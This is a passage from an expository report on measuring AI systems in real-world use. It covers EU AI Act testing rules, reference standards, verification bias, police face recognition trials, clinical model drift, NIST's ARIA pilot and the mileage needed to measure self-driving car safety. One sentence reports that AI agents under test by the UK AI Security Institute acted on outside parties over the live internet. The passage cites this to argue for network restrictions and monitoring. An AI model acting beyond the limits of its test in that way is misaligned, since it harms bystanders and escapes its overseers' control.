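Errors may also come in clusters. Three errors in one morning could all come from the same broken camera. So when the number of errors reaches the limit, it is often better to pause the study, find the cause, and decide whether to continue. If the team changes the system, it should restart the count from zero.

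### Consent and Article 60 of the EU AI Act

Patients in the AMIE study gave written consent, and the invitation told them that refusing would not affect their care. They received $25 for the chat, and the investigators raised the payment to $50 when recruitment was slow. Payments like this are common, but a large payment can make it harder for someone short of money to refuse.

The European Union's AI Act sets legal conditions for field tests of AI systems. It exempts most research and testing before a product's release, but Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Article 60 applies to such tests of high-risk systems outside regulatory sandboxes (test programmes that an authority supervises).

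The provider, usually the developer, must first write a plan that describes the test's methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring. The national market surveillance authority has to approve it. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60*, if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law requires an explicit decision. The provider must also register the test. The test can run for up to six months and be extended once by the same length.

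Under the EU AI Act's conditions, set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions*, suitably qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The provider must report any serious incident and immediately reduce the danger or, failing that, suspend the test. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, participants must consent freely after receiving clear information about the test's purpose and any inconvenience. Law enforcement tests can go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but they must not harm the people involved, and the provider must delete those people's personal data afterwards.

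It is easier to promise that a system's effects can be reversed for some systems than for others. A collision can't be reversed, but an employer can ignore a program's advice to reject a job applicant, as long as someone reviews the decision before the job has gone to another person.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left these conditions unchanged but extended the testing rules in Article 60. The article previously covered only a list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. It now also covers AI in products such as medical devices, although any separate rules on testing those products still apply. The new testing provisions began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

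A new Article 60a lets member states allow tests of AI in another group of products, which includes cars, trains and aircraft. A state that does so must adopt its own framework and require the provider and the authority to agree on a testing plan. The framework must include Article 60's conditions on consent, qualified oversight and withdrawal, but it need not include the one on reversibility, probably because a moving vehicle could not meet it. The regulation still requires a high level of protection for health and safety, so the supervisor and the limits on where the vehicle can go must provide more of it.

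### People who never agreed to take part

Elaine Herzberg had not agreed to take part in Uber's test. A company can ask its safety drivers and passengers for consent, but not everyone who might cross the road. The AI Act does not clearly solve this, because it defines the subject of a test as someone who participates in it, which seems to leave out a passing pedestrian.

One reasonable standard is that testing a self-driving car should not put bystanders at more risk than ordinary driving does. Early in a test, the car has driven too little for the company to show this from its record. The company has to rely instead on evidence that the safety driver can take over in time, and on limits such as low speeds, quiet roads and good weather. An outside authority should check that evidence, because the company has a financial interest in starting the test and bystanders have no say in it.

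A hospital study can also affect people who are not taking part. If a program produces many false alarms, the staff who check them have less time for other patients, including those who declined to join the study. When investigators randomise whole clinics, a patient who objects may have to find another clinic. Investigators can track waiting times for everyone on the ward and offer patients care without the system where that is practical.

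Software agents, which act on a computer with little supervision, can affect bystanders anywhere. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that agents under test had acted on outside parties over the live internet. A team can reduce this risk by blocking all connections except those the test needs, and by having someone watch the connection log and shut the agents down if necessary.

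## Deciding what the system got right and wrong

A stopping rule is based on a count of serious errors, so someone first has to decide which outputs were errors. Field cases arrive without answers, and investigators need a reference standard, a separate source of answers, before they can score the system. Mistakes in the reference standard distort the system's score.

### Where the answers come from

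| Source of the answer | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Later outcome | The patient does or does not go to intensive care within 24 hours of a prediction | It may arrive late, and staff who saw the prediction may have changed it |
| Expert panel | Doctors review the notes without seeing the program's output | Experts disagree, and they can judge only what someone wrote down |
| Second instrument | A genetic test checks a prediction from a tissue slide | It may fail on the same difficult samples as the system |
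| User reports | A driver reports that the car braked for no reason | People report only the errors they notice |
| Planted cases | A volunteer on a watchlist walks past a face recognition camera | Planted cases may be easier than real ones |

Even a good reference standard can badly distort the results when real cases are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and that the reference standard finds all 20 but also wrongly labels 1% of the other 980, about 10 patients, as ill. A perfect program would flag only the 20 who are ill, but it would seem to have missed 10 of 30 cases, for a measured sensitivity of about 67%.

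Expert panels need some protection against this. Like the panel in the Kenyan trial, they should work without knowing which cases involved the system, and at least two experts should judge the same cases separately. But the share of cases on which they agree can be misleading. Suppose that two reviewers each find 5 errors in 100 outputs, but only 2 of these are the same. They agree on 94 outputs, because both called 92 of them correct. Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement expected by chance:

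Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each picked 5 of the 100 outputs at random as errors, they would agree on 90.5% of the outputs on average. The reviewers agreed on 94%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.37, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measures of agreement, discusses how uneven labels and missing judgements affect them. It recommends reporting confidence intervals and analysing the disagreements, which here are the six outputs that only one reviewer called an error.

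### When investigators check only some of the cases

Checking every case is often too expensive, so teams tend to check the ones the system flags. Suppose a system flags 100 of 1,000 cases. Experts check all 100, but only a random 90 of the other 900.

| Group | Cases | Checked | Real among those checked | Estimated real in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
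| Not flagged | 900 | 90 | 2 | 20 |

If the team counts only the checked cases, the system caught 60 of 62 real cases, a sensitivity of 97%. But the experts checked only a tenth of the unflagged cases, so each missed case they found stands for about ten. The better estimate is 60 of 80, or 75%. Medical statisticians call this error verification bias, using "verification" to mean confirming a diagnosis.

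Counting only checked cases also makes specificity look too low. The experts found 40 false alarms and 88 correct negatives, which gives a specificity of 69%. Scaling the correct negatives up to 880 raises it to 96%.

The corrected sensitivity is still very uncertain because it depends on just two missed cases. Finding two real cases in a sample of 90 is compatible with a true rate of about 0.3% to 7.8%, or between 2 and 70 missed cases among the 900. Sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 46% to 96%, even before allowing for other sources of error. If the experts checked 270 unflagged cases and found six real ones, the range would narrow to about 58% to 89%.

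The team could also check more of the cases where a miss is most likely. For example, it could check half of the unflagged cases that scored just below the threshold and one in 20 of the rest. Each miss found in the first group would then count as 2, and each in the second as 20. This works only if the experts choose cases at random within each group. If they check the unflagged patients whom a doctor is worried about, they will probably find more real cases than a random sample would, and scaling up will overestimate the number of misses.

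### Planted cases and police face recognition

Random checks are an impractical way to find missed cases when real cases are very rare. Suppose one passer-by in 5,000 is on a police watchlist and a camera system misses one in ten of them. Officers would have to identify about 50,000 people to find one miss. Testers can avoid this by adding volunteers' photographs to the watchlist and sending the volunteers past the cameras among ordinary pedestrians. If a volunteer passes without an alert, the testers know the system missed them.

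The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, ran the best-known British tests of this kind. London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police knew from NIST's earlier tests that their algorithm performed well, but they wanted to know how it would perform in operational settings, according to *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (Science & Technology in Policing, 2023). National Physical Laboratory (2023) describes tests of three uses: live cameras, searches with images from past events, and searches that an officer starts on the spot.

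The results depended heavily on the match threshold, the similarity score at which the system reports a match. Computer Weekly reports that NPL found no statistically significant difference between demographic groups at a threshold of 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 10,000 people on the watchlist, the live system falsely matched about one person in 6,000. NPL's Tony Mansfield told MPs that the system began to show a bias against Black people at low thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*. He believed the police did not use such thresholds.

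NPL's latest live face recognition test (National Physical Laboratory, 2026) covers a different program, Corsight's Apollo 4. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* reports that Apollo 4 identified 89% of the people it should have. It falsely matched about one person in 5,700 when the watchlist had 18,000 images, and one in 57,000 when it had 1,800. The rate was higher with the longer list because each passer-by was compared with ten times as many images.

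At these rates, if 100,000 people passed the camera and 20 of them were on the longer watchlist, the system would produce about 18 correct alerts and 18 false ones. Police can count the false alerts by checking people's identities, but they could not estimate the 89% detection rate without planted volunteers, because they would not know how many people on the list walked past unnoticed.

Planted volunteers may still be easier to recognise than wanted people, who may hide their faces or appear on the watchlist only in an old photograph. The 2026 test reused the 2023 dataset, which makes the two programs easier to compare. But this means the newer result comes from a laboratory test on stored material, which can't reveal a badly placed camera in a new town. Biometric Update reports that Essex Police, which uses Corsight's program, had quoted an accuracy figure from NPL's test of the other program.

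NPL has also tested the program that compares suspects' images with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, again using stored images from the Metropolitan Police dataset (National Physical Laboratory, 2025). Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the program misidentified Black and Asian people and women at significantly higher rates than white men. They also report that police forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The number of suspects a search produces is a poor measure of its usefulness because it includes false matches.

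### Answers that arrive late

Scoring a program's predictions before all the outcomes are known can bias the score. Suppose 12 of 100 patients will have a serious complication within 30 days, half of them in the first 10 days. On day 10, the hospital knows of six complications. If it counts the other 94 patients as safe, the rate appears to be 6%, and a program that correctly predicted 12% seems to have predicted twice the actual risk. Counting only the patients whose outcome is already certain would be worse, because all six had complications. The hospital has to wait until day 30 to score the whole group.

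Meanwhile, drift may be making the system less accurate. If delays in blood results begin on 1 March, the program's predictions may get worse that day, but the first affected patients' 30-day outcomes won't be complete until 31 March. The hospital would then need several more weeks of outcomes to distinguish a real decline from chance.

### Four clinical systems after release

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after release. Together they made about 1.8 million predictions, and nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds during that time. System A predicted transfers to intensive care, B predicted sepsis, C helped doctors at outpatient clinics diagnose patients, and D used CT and MR scans to predict adverse outcomes within 30 days.

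Besides AUC, Kopanitsa measured calibration, which shows whether the predicted risks are right, so that about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. A system can rank patients perfectly and still give everyone twice their true risk. Investigators can check calibration by fitting a line:

Log-odds of actual risk = intercept + slope × log-odds of predicted risk

The log-odds of a risk p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Good calibration gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme.

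| System | AUC before release, in the first 6 months, and later | Calibration slope in the same periods | Usual wait for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: intensive care | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1 to 3 days |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3 to 14 days |
| C: diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2 to 8 weeks |
| D: scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 7 to 30 days |

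System A's intercept also fell, from 0.02 to −0.36. If its final slope and intercept come from the same fitted line, a predicted risk of 80% meant an actual risk of about 65%, and a predicted 5% meant about 8%. Staff using a fixed threshold could have spent time on patients whose risk was lower than predicted and missed others whose risk was higher.

A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have noticed little wrong with systems A and B in the first six months, although their calibration had already slipped. System D fits this pattern less well because its AUC fell by 0.03 in the same period.

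The most useful early warnings came from the systems' inputs. Some predictions lacked recent vital signs, or were made before blood results came back or staff finished their notes. In all four systems, calibration tended to be worse when more inputs were missing, and in three it was also clearly worse when data arrived late. Changes in patient demographics had no clear link with calibration in any of them. The input problems appeared before or alongside the decline in calibration, and a hospital can detect them when the system makes a prediction, without waiting for outcomes. Kopanitsa recommends using them to decide when to investigate, then checking accuracy once the outcomes arrive.

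This is sensible advice, but the study can't show that missing data caused the decline. Some of the initial drop may come from differences between the validation records and live data, rather than a change over time. The further drop after six months is better evidence of drift.

Part of the decline may also have occurred because staff acted on alerts and prevented some of the predicted outcomes, as with the Epic sepsis model. Systems A and B, which prompted staff to act, had the largest falls in calibration. However, the share of System A's cases that ended in a transfer to intensive care stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, which makes a very large effect of this kind less likely. Kopanitsa acknowledges the problem but did not model it. The study also excluded systems whose models or thresholds staff had changed, so it cannot show how well hospitals correct drift.

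### Scoring conversations in NIST's ARIA pilot

A request for a dinner recipe has thousands of acceptable answers, whereas the question of whether a patient went to intensive care has only one. The *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) argues that comparing outputs with a fixed set of correct answers therefore doesn't suit language models. ARIA, a NIST research programme, instead combines ratings from trained annotators with questionnaires that users fill in.

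*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot, ARIA 0.1, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications planned meals, planned trips or gave information about television series without spoilers. NIST tested them at three levels. In model testing, it sent the applications a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make them break their rules, for example by suggesting a recipe that contained an ingredient the user was allergic to. In field testing, people used them for ordinary requests.

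NIST (2025) reports that seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues. In 111 of 741 judgements (15%) about whether an application had broken its rules, the annotator could not decide.

NIST published example scores for three of the applications, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher means more risk. It averaged the annotators' ratings and took the median of the field testers' questionnaire answers. It then averaged the annotators' and users' results at each level, except in model testing, which had no user questionnaire. The overall score is the highest of the three levels. One meal planner scored 6.30 in model testing, 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in field testing, so its overall score was 6.30, whereas an average of the three would have been 4.16. Taking the highest score prevents low scores at other levels from offsetting a high one, but it also lets one small, unusual set of prompts determine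 the overall score.

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) suggests three explanations for the meal planner's results. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the model may have struggled with scripted prompts, or the prompts may not have resembled real requests. Annotators rated five of the same qualities in both model testing and field testing, and their average fell from 6.30 to about 2.84. Users missing problems can't explain that drop, because users didn't make these ratings. Either the conversations must have differed or the annotators must have judged them differently. The scripted prompts were odd, because all but one asked how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. One of these was for a vegetarian, and another specified "the more raw, the better".

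For a television application, field testers gave a risk score of 5.00 and annotators gave 3.58. The typical tester rated the information in the middle of the scale for being helpful, complete and satisfying, so testers seem to have been lukewarm rather than angry. On spoilers, the disagreement went the other way. The median tester strongly disagreed that the application had revealed any, a score of 0, while annotators scored rule-breaking in the same level of testing at 3.26. The annotators also counted withholding permitted information as a violation, which may explain part of the difference. Someone who hasn't seen the later episodes may also not recognise a spoiler, so a knowledgeable annotator is probably a better judge of spoilers than a user is, though users can better judge their own satisfaction.

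NIST warns against comparing the applications' scores, because the applications did different tasks. The television application's score of 4.29 and the meal planner's 6.30 therefore don't show that the television application was safer. The samples were also small, with 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions, and Greenberg and colleagues had not yet worked out how to calculate the uncertainty in the scores.

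### Why ARIA's field tests are only partly field evidence

ARIA's field testing was closer to a staged task with recruited people than to a study of routine use. NIST's *ARIA Design Document* describes the environment as one that simulates deployment. Testers could write whatever they liked, but NIST gave them the task. The instructions began with phrases such as "Suppose you want to plan a meal", and testers did not have to cook the meal. A parent planning dinner for a child with a nut allergy has more reason than a tester to check the ingredients, because a mistake could harm the child.

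Some tasks were also stand-ins for more serious ones. NIST used television spoilers to represent information that an application should withhold, such as details of dangerous biological materials. This lets researchers safely study how people get around restrictions. But a volunteer looking for spoilers may give up sooner than someone seeking dangerous information, who may try for weeks.

NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* states that the programme is not designed for operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes. A hospital or bank should therefore not treat an ARIA score as approval to use an application. The programme continues, and in September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning similar evaluations.

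### FRAME and larger panels of users

The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME) takes up many of the same ideas outside NIST. Its white paper, *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026), is by two people who worked on ARIA's plan. Reva Schwartz led the ARIA programme when NIST launched it (Industrial Cyber, *NIST launches ARIA program to assess societal impacts, ensure trustworthy AI systems*). FRAME is an unofficial successor to ARIA, with shared people and methods. It grew out of a working group at the non-profit Humane Intelligence and is based at Virginia State University.

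FRAME plans to recruit panels of thousands of people to use commercial AI systems remotely. Participants would describe what they did with each answer, including whether they corrected it, worked around it or gave up, and software would log their steps. A scripted program would work through the same scenarios. Human scorers and a language model would then label both sets of conversations using the same criteria.

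This design could help distinguish between explanations for results like the meal planner's. If the human scorers found more problems in the scripted conversations than in the participants' conversations, the prompts would be a likely cause. If the language model and the human scorers disagreed about the same conversation, the scoring would need checking. Schwartz and Waters treat the language model's labels as a baseline for comparison, not the correct answers.

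Larger panels would make the scores more precise, and repeated sessions could show whether people come to rely on a system too much. But participants would still work through scenarios that researchers had designed, in an environment that imitates their workplace. Schwartz and Waters defend this as a way to protect private data and avoid exposing people to harm. They have published a plan but no results, and they have yet to settle the formulas for their measures. To find out how well the panels predict ordinary use, FRAME would need to compare its results with records from workplaces that use the same systems.

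## How much use it takes to measure rare failures

Even with a perfect reference standard, investigators can't score failures that haven't happened. For example, the 100 AMIE chats that no physician stopped may have been too few to include a bad one. A short calculation shows which failure rates a clean record can rule out.

### What a clean record rules out

As in the stopping-rule calculation, suppose that uses are independent and that each has the same chance p of failing. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which a record this clean would occur only 5% of the time:

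(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. For AMIE's 100 chats, the exact limit is 2.95% and the shortcut gives 3%. To lower the limit to one in 1,000, the investigators would have needed about 3,000 consecutive chats without a stop.

For a car or a robot, it makes more sense to count miles or hours than uses. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−λm), and the upper limit is 3.0/m. After one failure, the limit is the rate at which one failure or none would occur 5% of the time:

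e^(−λm) × (1 + λm) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 4.7/m

A single failure therefore means driving 58% further to establish the same limit.

| Failures observed | Upper limit on the rate | Uses needed for a limit of one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/m | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/m | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/m | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/m | 7,800 |
| 10 | 17.0/m | 17,000 |

A team has to count every failure of the version it is testing. If it restarted the count after each failure, even an unreliable system would eventually complete 3,000 uses in a row without failing, just by luck.

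### Miles needed to measure deaths

The best-known use of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research organisation RAND. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3.0 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance that self-driving cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

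Kalra and Paddock call this a lower bound, because real cars will have some fatal crashes. They also worked out how far cars would have to drive to measure their death rate to within 20%, and to show that it was 20% lower than the human rate. For the second of these, they used a formula similar to the one for trial sizes:

Miles = r × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (h − r)]²

Here h is the human rate per mile and r is the car's assumed rate. The two numbers correspond to 95% confidence and 80% power.

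| What the miles should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

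For an improvement of only 5%, the last figure for deaths rises to 215 billion miles, about a fourteenth of the distance Americans drive in a year. Even these distances are underestimates, because Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that passes the test today may not pass it in ten years.

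*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates like these assume a normal distribution (a bell curve), which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated another way. It also makes little difference to the 11 billion miles, because even the safer cars would have about 100 deaths over that distance.

The objection is right for a much safer car. If the true death rate were 80% below the human one, the formula would give 177 million miles, which can't be enough, because even a record with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles, with no more than two deaths allowed. A large improvement therefore takes far fewer miles to demonstrate than a small one, but still more than twice the 275 million minimum.

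### Rates that testing cannot reach

Engineers met this problem in aircraft software long before self-driving cars. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems that should fail less than about once in a billion hours, a common target for the most dangerous faults in airliners. By the 3/n rule, showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one computer, or 340 years on 1,000 computers running at once.

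Redundancy doesn't reduce the testing needed to measure rare failures. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 uses should fail together only once in ten billion if their failures are independent. But programmers tend to make similar mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so the failures may not be independent. Butler and Finelli argued that proving independence would take as much testing as measuring the rare failures directly.

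Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an assessor starts with no strong opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for t hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failure is roughly t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only about one in two. To be 99.9% sure that the program will not fail during a ten-hour flight, the assessor would need to see it run for about 10,000 hours without failure.

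It is much easier to test whether a system matches human drivers. Their rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death per 3.7 million hours at 25 miles an hour, or about 270 times the failure rate that Butler and Finelli considered. A large fleet can drive enough miles to test this, but only after its developer has released it.

### What Waymo's mileage can show

Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison of its taxis with human drivers, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the study sorted crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports 96% fewer of these collisions and 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers.

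Waymo has since extended the comparison on its safety website to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. The update has not been peer reviewed, but it follows the published method, and outsiders can download the data. The table shows the main types of crash in which anyone reported an injury, regardless of fault.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Difference |
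|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% fewer |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% fewer |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% fewer |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |

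All of these differences are statistically significant. The evidence is weaker for crashes that set off an airbag. Waymo had 9 such head-on crashes, compared with 13 expected at the human rate, and 19 such secondary crashes, compared with 30 expected. Neither difference is statistically significant.

Waymo's cars have also driven enough miles to support a conclusion about serious injuries. Waymo's percentages imply about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. By the earlier table, three events in 271.3 million miles give an upper limit of 0.029 per million miles. The human rate is 0.21 per million miles, about seven times that limit, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

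Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference in deaths, and it does not report fatal crashes separately. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance. Even if Waymo had caused none, the upper limit on its death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate. With one death, the limit would be 1.75.

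Waymo drove about 51 million miles between April and June 2026, more than twice what Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet would cover in a year. At that pace, it would reach 580 million miles in about another year and a half, but reaching the 11 billion needed to demonstrate a 20% improvement would take more than 50 years.

### Disputes over the human baseline

Waymo must report almost any contact that causes damage, while many human drivers never report their crashes. The company therefore assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, which raises the human rate from about 2.56 to 3.77 per million miles. Waymo's own rate is 0.67, which is 82% lower than the adjusted human rate and 74% lower than the unadjusted one. The finding that Waymo has fewer injury crashes per mile therefore doesn't depend on the adjustment.

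For *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research body, researchers read the companies' crash reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate per mile 68% lower than human drivers'. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

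With 64 crashes, random variation alone gives a range of about 59% to 75% for the overall reduction. The researchers' judgement about which crashes to keep adds uncertainty. But Waymo would have needed about 200 such crashes to match the human rate, so errors in that judgement could explain the whole reduction only if the researchers had wrongly discarded about two crashes for every one they kept.

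The results for single cities are less certain. IIHS found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but the two figures needn't agree, because IIHS also counted crashes without injuries and its data ended in 2024. When Waymo calculates the human crash rate, it gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most, which are often busy areas where people crash more. This adjustment is reasonable, but it makes the human rate depend on a model as well as a count.

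Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics object to the comparison with average drivers because these include distracted people and people in old cars. They argue that the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, described in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), partly addresses this objection. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars, so newer cars explain very little of the difference.

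That study still includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A city deciding whether driverless taxis will make its streets safer should compare them with the drivers it has, but a careful driver deciding whether to ride in one would want a comparison with careful drivers, which the published figures don't provide.

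*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt, so Waymo would have fewer injuries even if it crashed as often. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's rate of airbag crashes is also 82% below the human rate, so empty cars can't account for most of the difference.

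*Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids some of these disputes by comparing the mix of crashes, which doesn't require mileage data. If driverless cars are especially good at avoiding one type of crash, that type should make up a smaller share of their total. This is true of intersection crashes in Waymo's figures, which make up about 39% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers and 8% of Waymo's. The method also works for the majority of companies, which don't publish their mileage. But it can't show whether a company's cars are safe, because cars that had ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

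### When uses are not independent or alike

All these limits assume that each use is an independent test of the same system. Suppose a program reads 300 eye photographs at each of ten clinics without a serious error. The 3/n rule gives a limit of 0.1% for the 3,000 photographs. But if the program fails only with a certain make of camera, and each clinic has one camera, the study has tested only ten cameras. The upper limit on the share of clinics with a problem is then 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. Similarly, 1,000 cars running the same software can all make the same mistake at the same new junction.

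Software updates cause a more obvious problem. If a fleet has driven 275 million miles without a death but received new driving software 25 million miles ago, counting only the new version's miles raises the upper limit from 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to 12. The older miles are still relevant if the update was small, but engineers have to judge how relevant, because the formula doesn't account for it.

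Waymo's comparison combines all its software versions. Separate estimates for each version would be less precise, as the figures for one quarter show. An earlier edition gave an injury crash rate of 0.71 per million miles up to March 2026. If Waymo did not revise any earlier counts, subtracting the March totals from the June totals leaves roughly 27 injury crashes over 50.7 million miles, or 0.53 per million. The 95% confidence interval, 0.35 to 0.77, includes the earlier rate, so even three months of driving by a very large fleet can't show whether its safety improved.

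Zheng and colleagues describe models in which the failure rate can change over time and vary with factors such as the company operating the car. These models suit frequent events such as disengagements. They use the times of past failures to estimate how the rate changes, so they offer little help with a failure that has never happened.

The conditions a system operates in can change even when its software doesn't. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) use the term "operational profile" for how likely each possible input is during operation. A system's overall failure rate is the average of its failure rates for each kind of input, weighted by how often that input occurs.

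Suppose a car fails on one in 1,000 snowy trips and one in a million dry trips. In a city where one trip in 1,000 is snowy, it fails about twice in a million trips. In a city where one trip in ten is snowy, the same car fails about 101 times in a million. The first city's record would give little warning of this, because it would contain few failures and about half of them would occur in dry weather. Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways and covers cities with hardly any snow, so it is poor evidence of how its cars perform on freeways or in snow.

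### Using evidence from before the field study

Developers usually have evidence about a system before it goes on the road, from simulations, track tests and design reviews. Bayesian inference can include this evidence. An assessor uses it to assign a probability to each possible failure rate, then updates those probabilities as the miles accumulate. But few assessors could defend a precise probability for every possible rate, and when failures are rare, the result can depend heavily on the probabilities they choose.

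Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) set out conservative Bayesian inference in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. The assessor has to make only one limited claim, such as being 90% sure that the car's death rate is no more than a tenth of the human one. Many sets of beliefs fit that claim, and the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

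With no deaths so far, the worst case is easy to find. It places the 90% at exactly a tenth of the human rate, the highest value the claim allows. It places the other 10% just above the human rate, where an unsafe car is most likely to produce a clean record by luck. If c is the assessor's initial confidence, a is a tenth of the human rate and h is the human rate, then after m miles without a death:

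Confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers = c × e^(−am) / [c × e^(−am) + (1 − c) × e^(−hm)]

| Initial confidence in a rate at or below a tenth of the human one | Miles without a death needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 76 million |
| 70% | 214 million |
| 50% | 300 million |

Strong earlier evidence can therefore save a developer about 200 million miles of driving. With weaker evidence, the method requires more than the 275 million miles of the standard calculation. The two results mean different things, because 95% here is the assessor's degree of belief, while the standard calculation limits how often a failure-free record could be misleading.

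The 90% is difficult to justify. The evidence for it has to come from somewhere other than the miles in the formula, or the assessor would be counting those miles twice. It also has to support a claim about an extremely low death rate, which testing could not establish. A simulator that has never produced a certain kind of crash may be leaving out whatever causes it.

Assessors of conventional software sometimes argue that a simple, carefully checked program may contain no dangerous faults. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that anyone could say this about a machine learning model for a real-world task, because its failures are too easy to find. Developers can still argue that the rest of the car will catch the model's errors, but they need evidence for that too.

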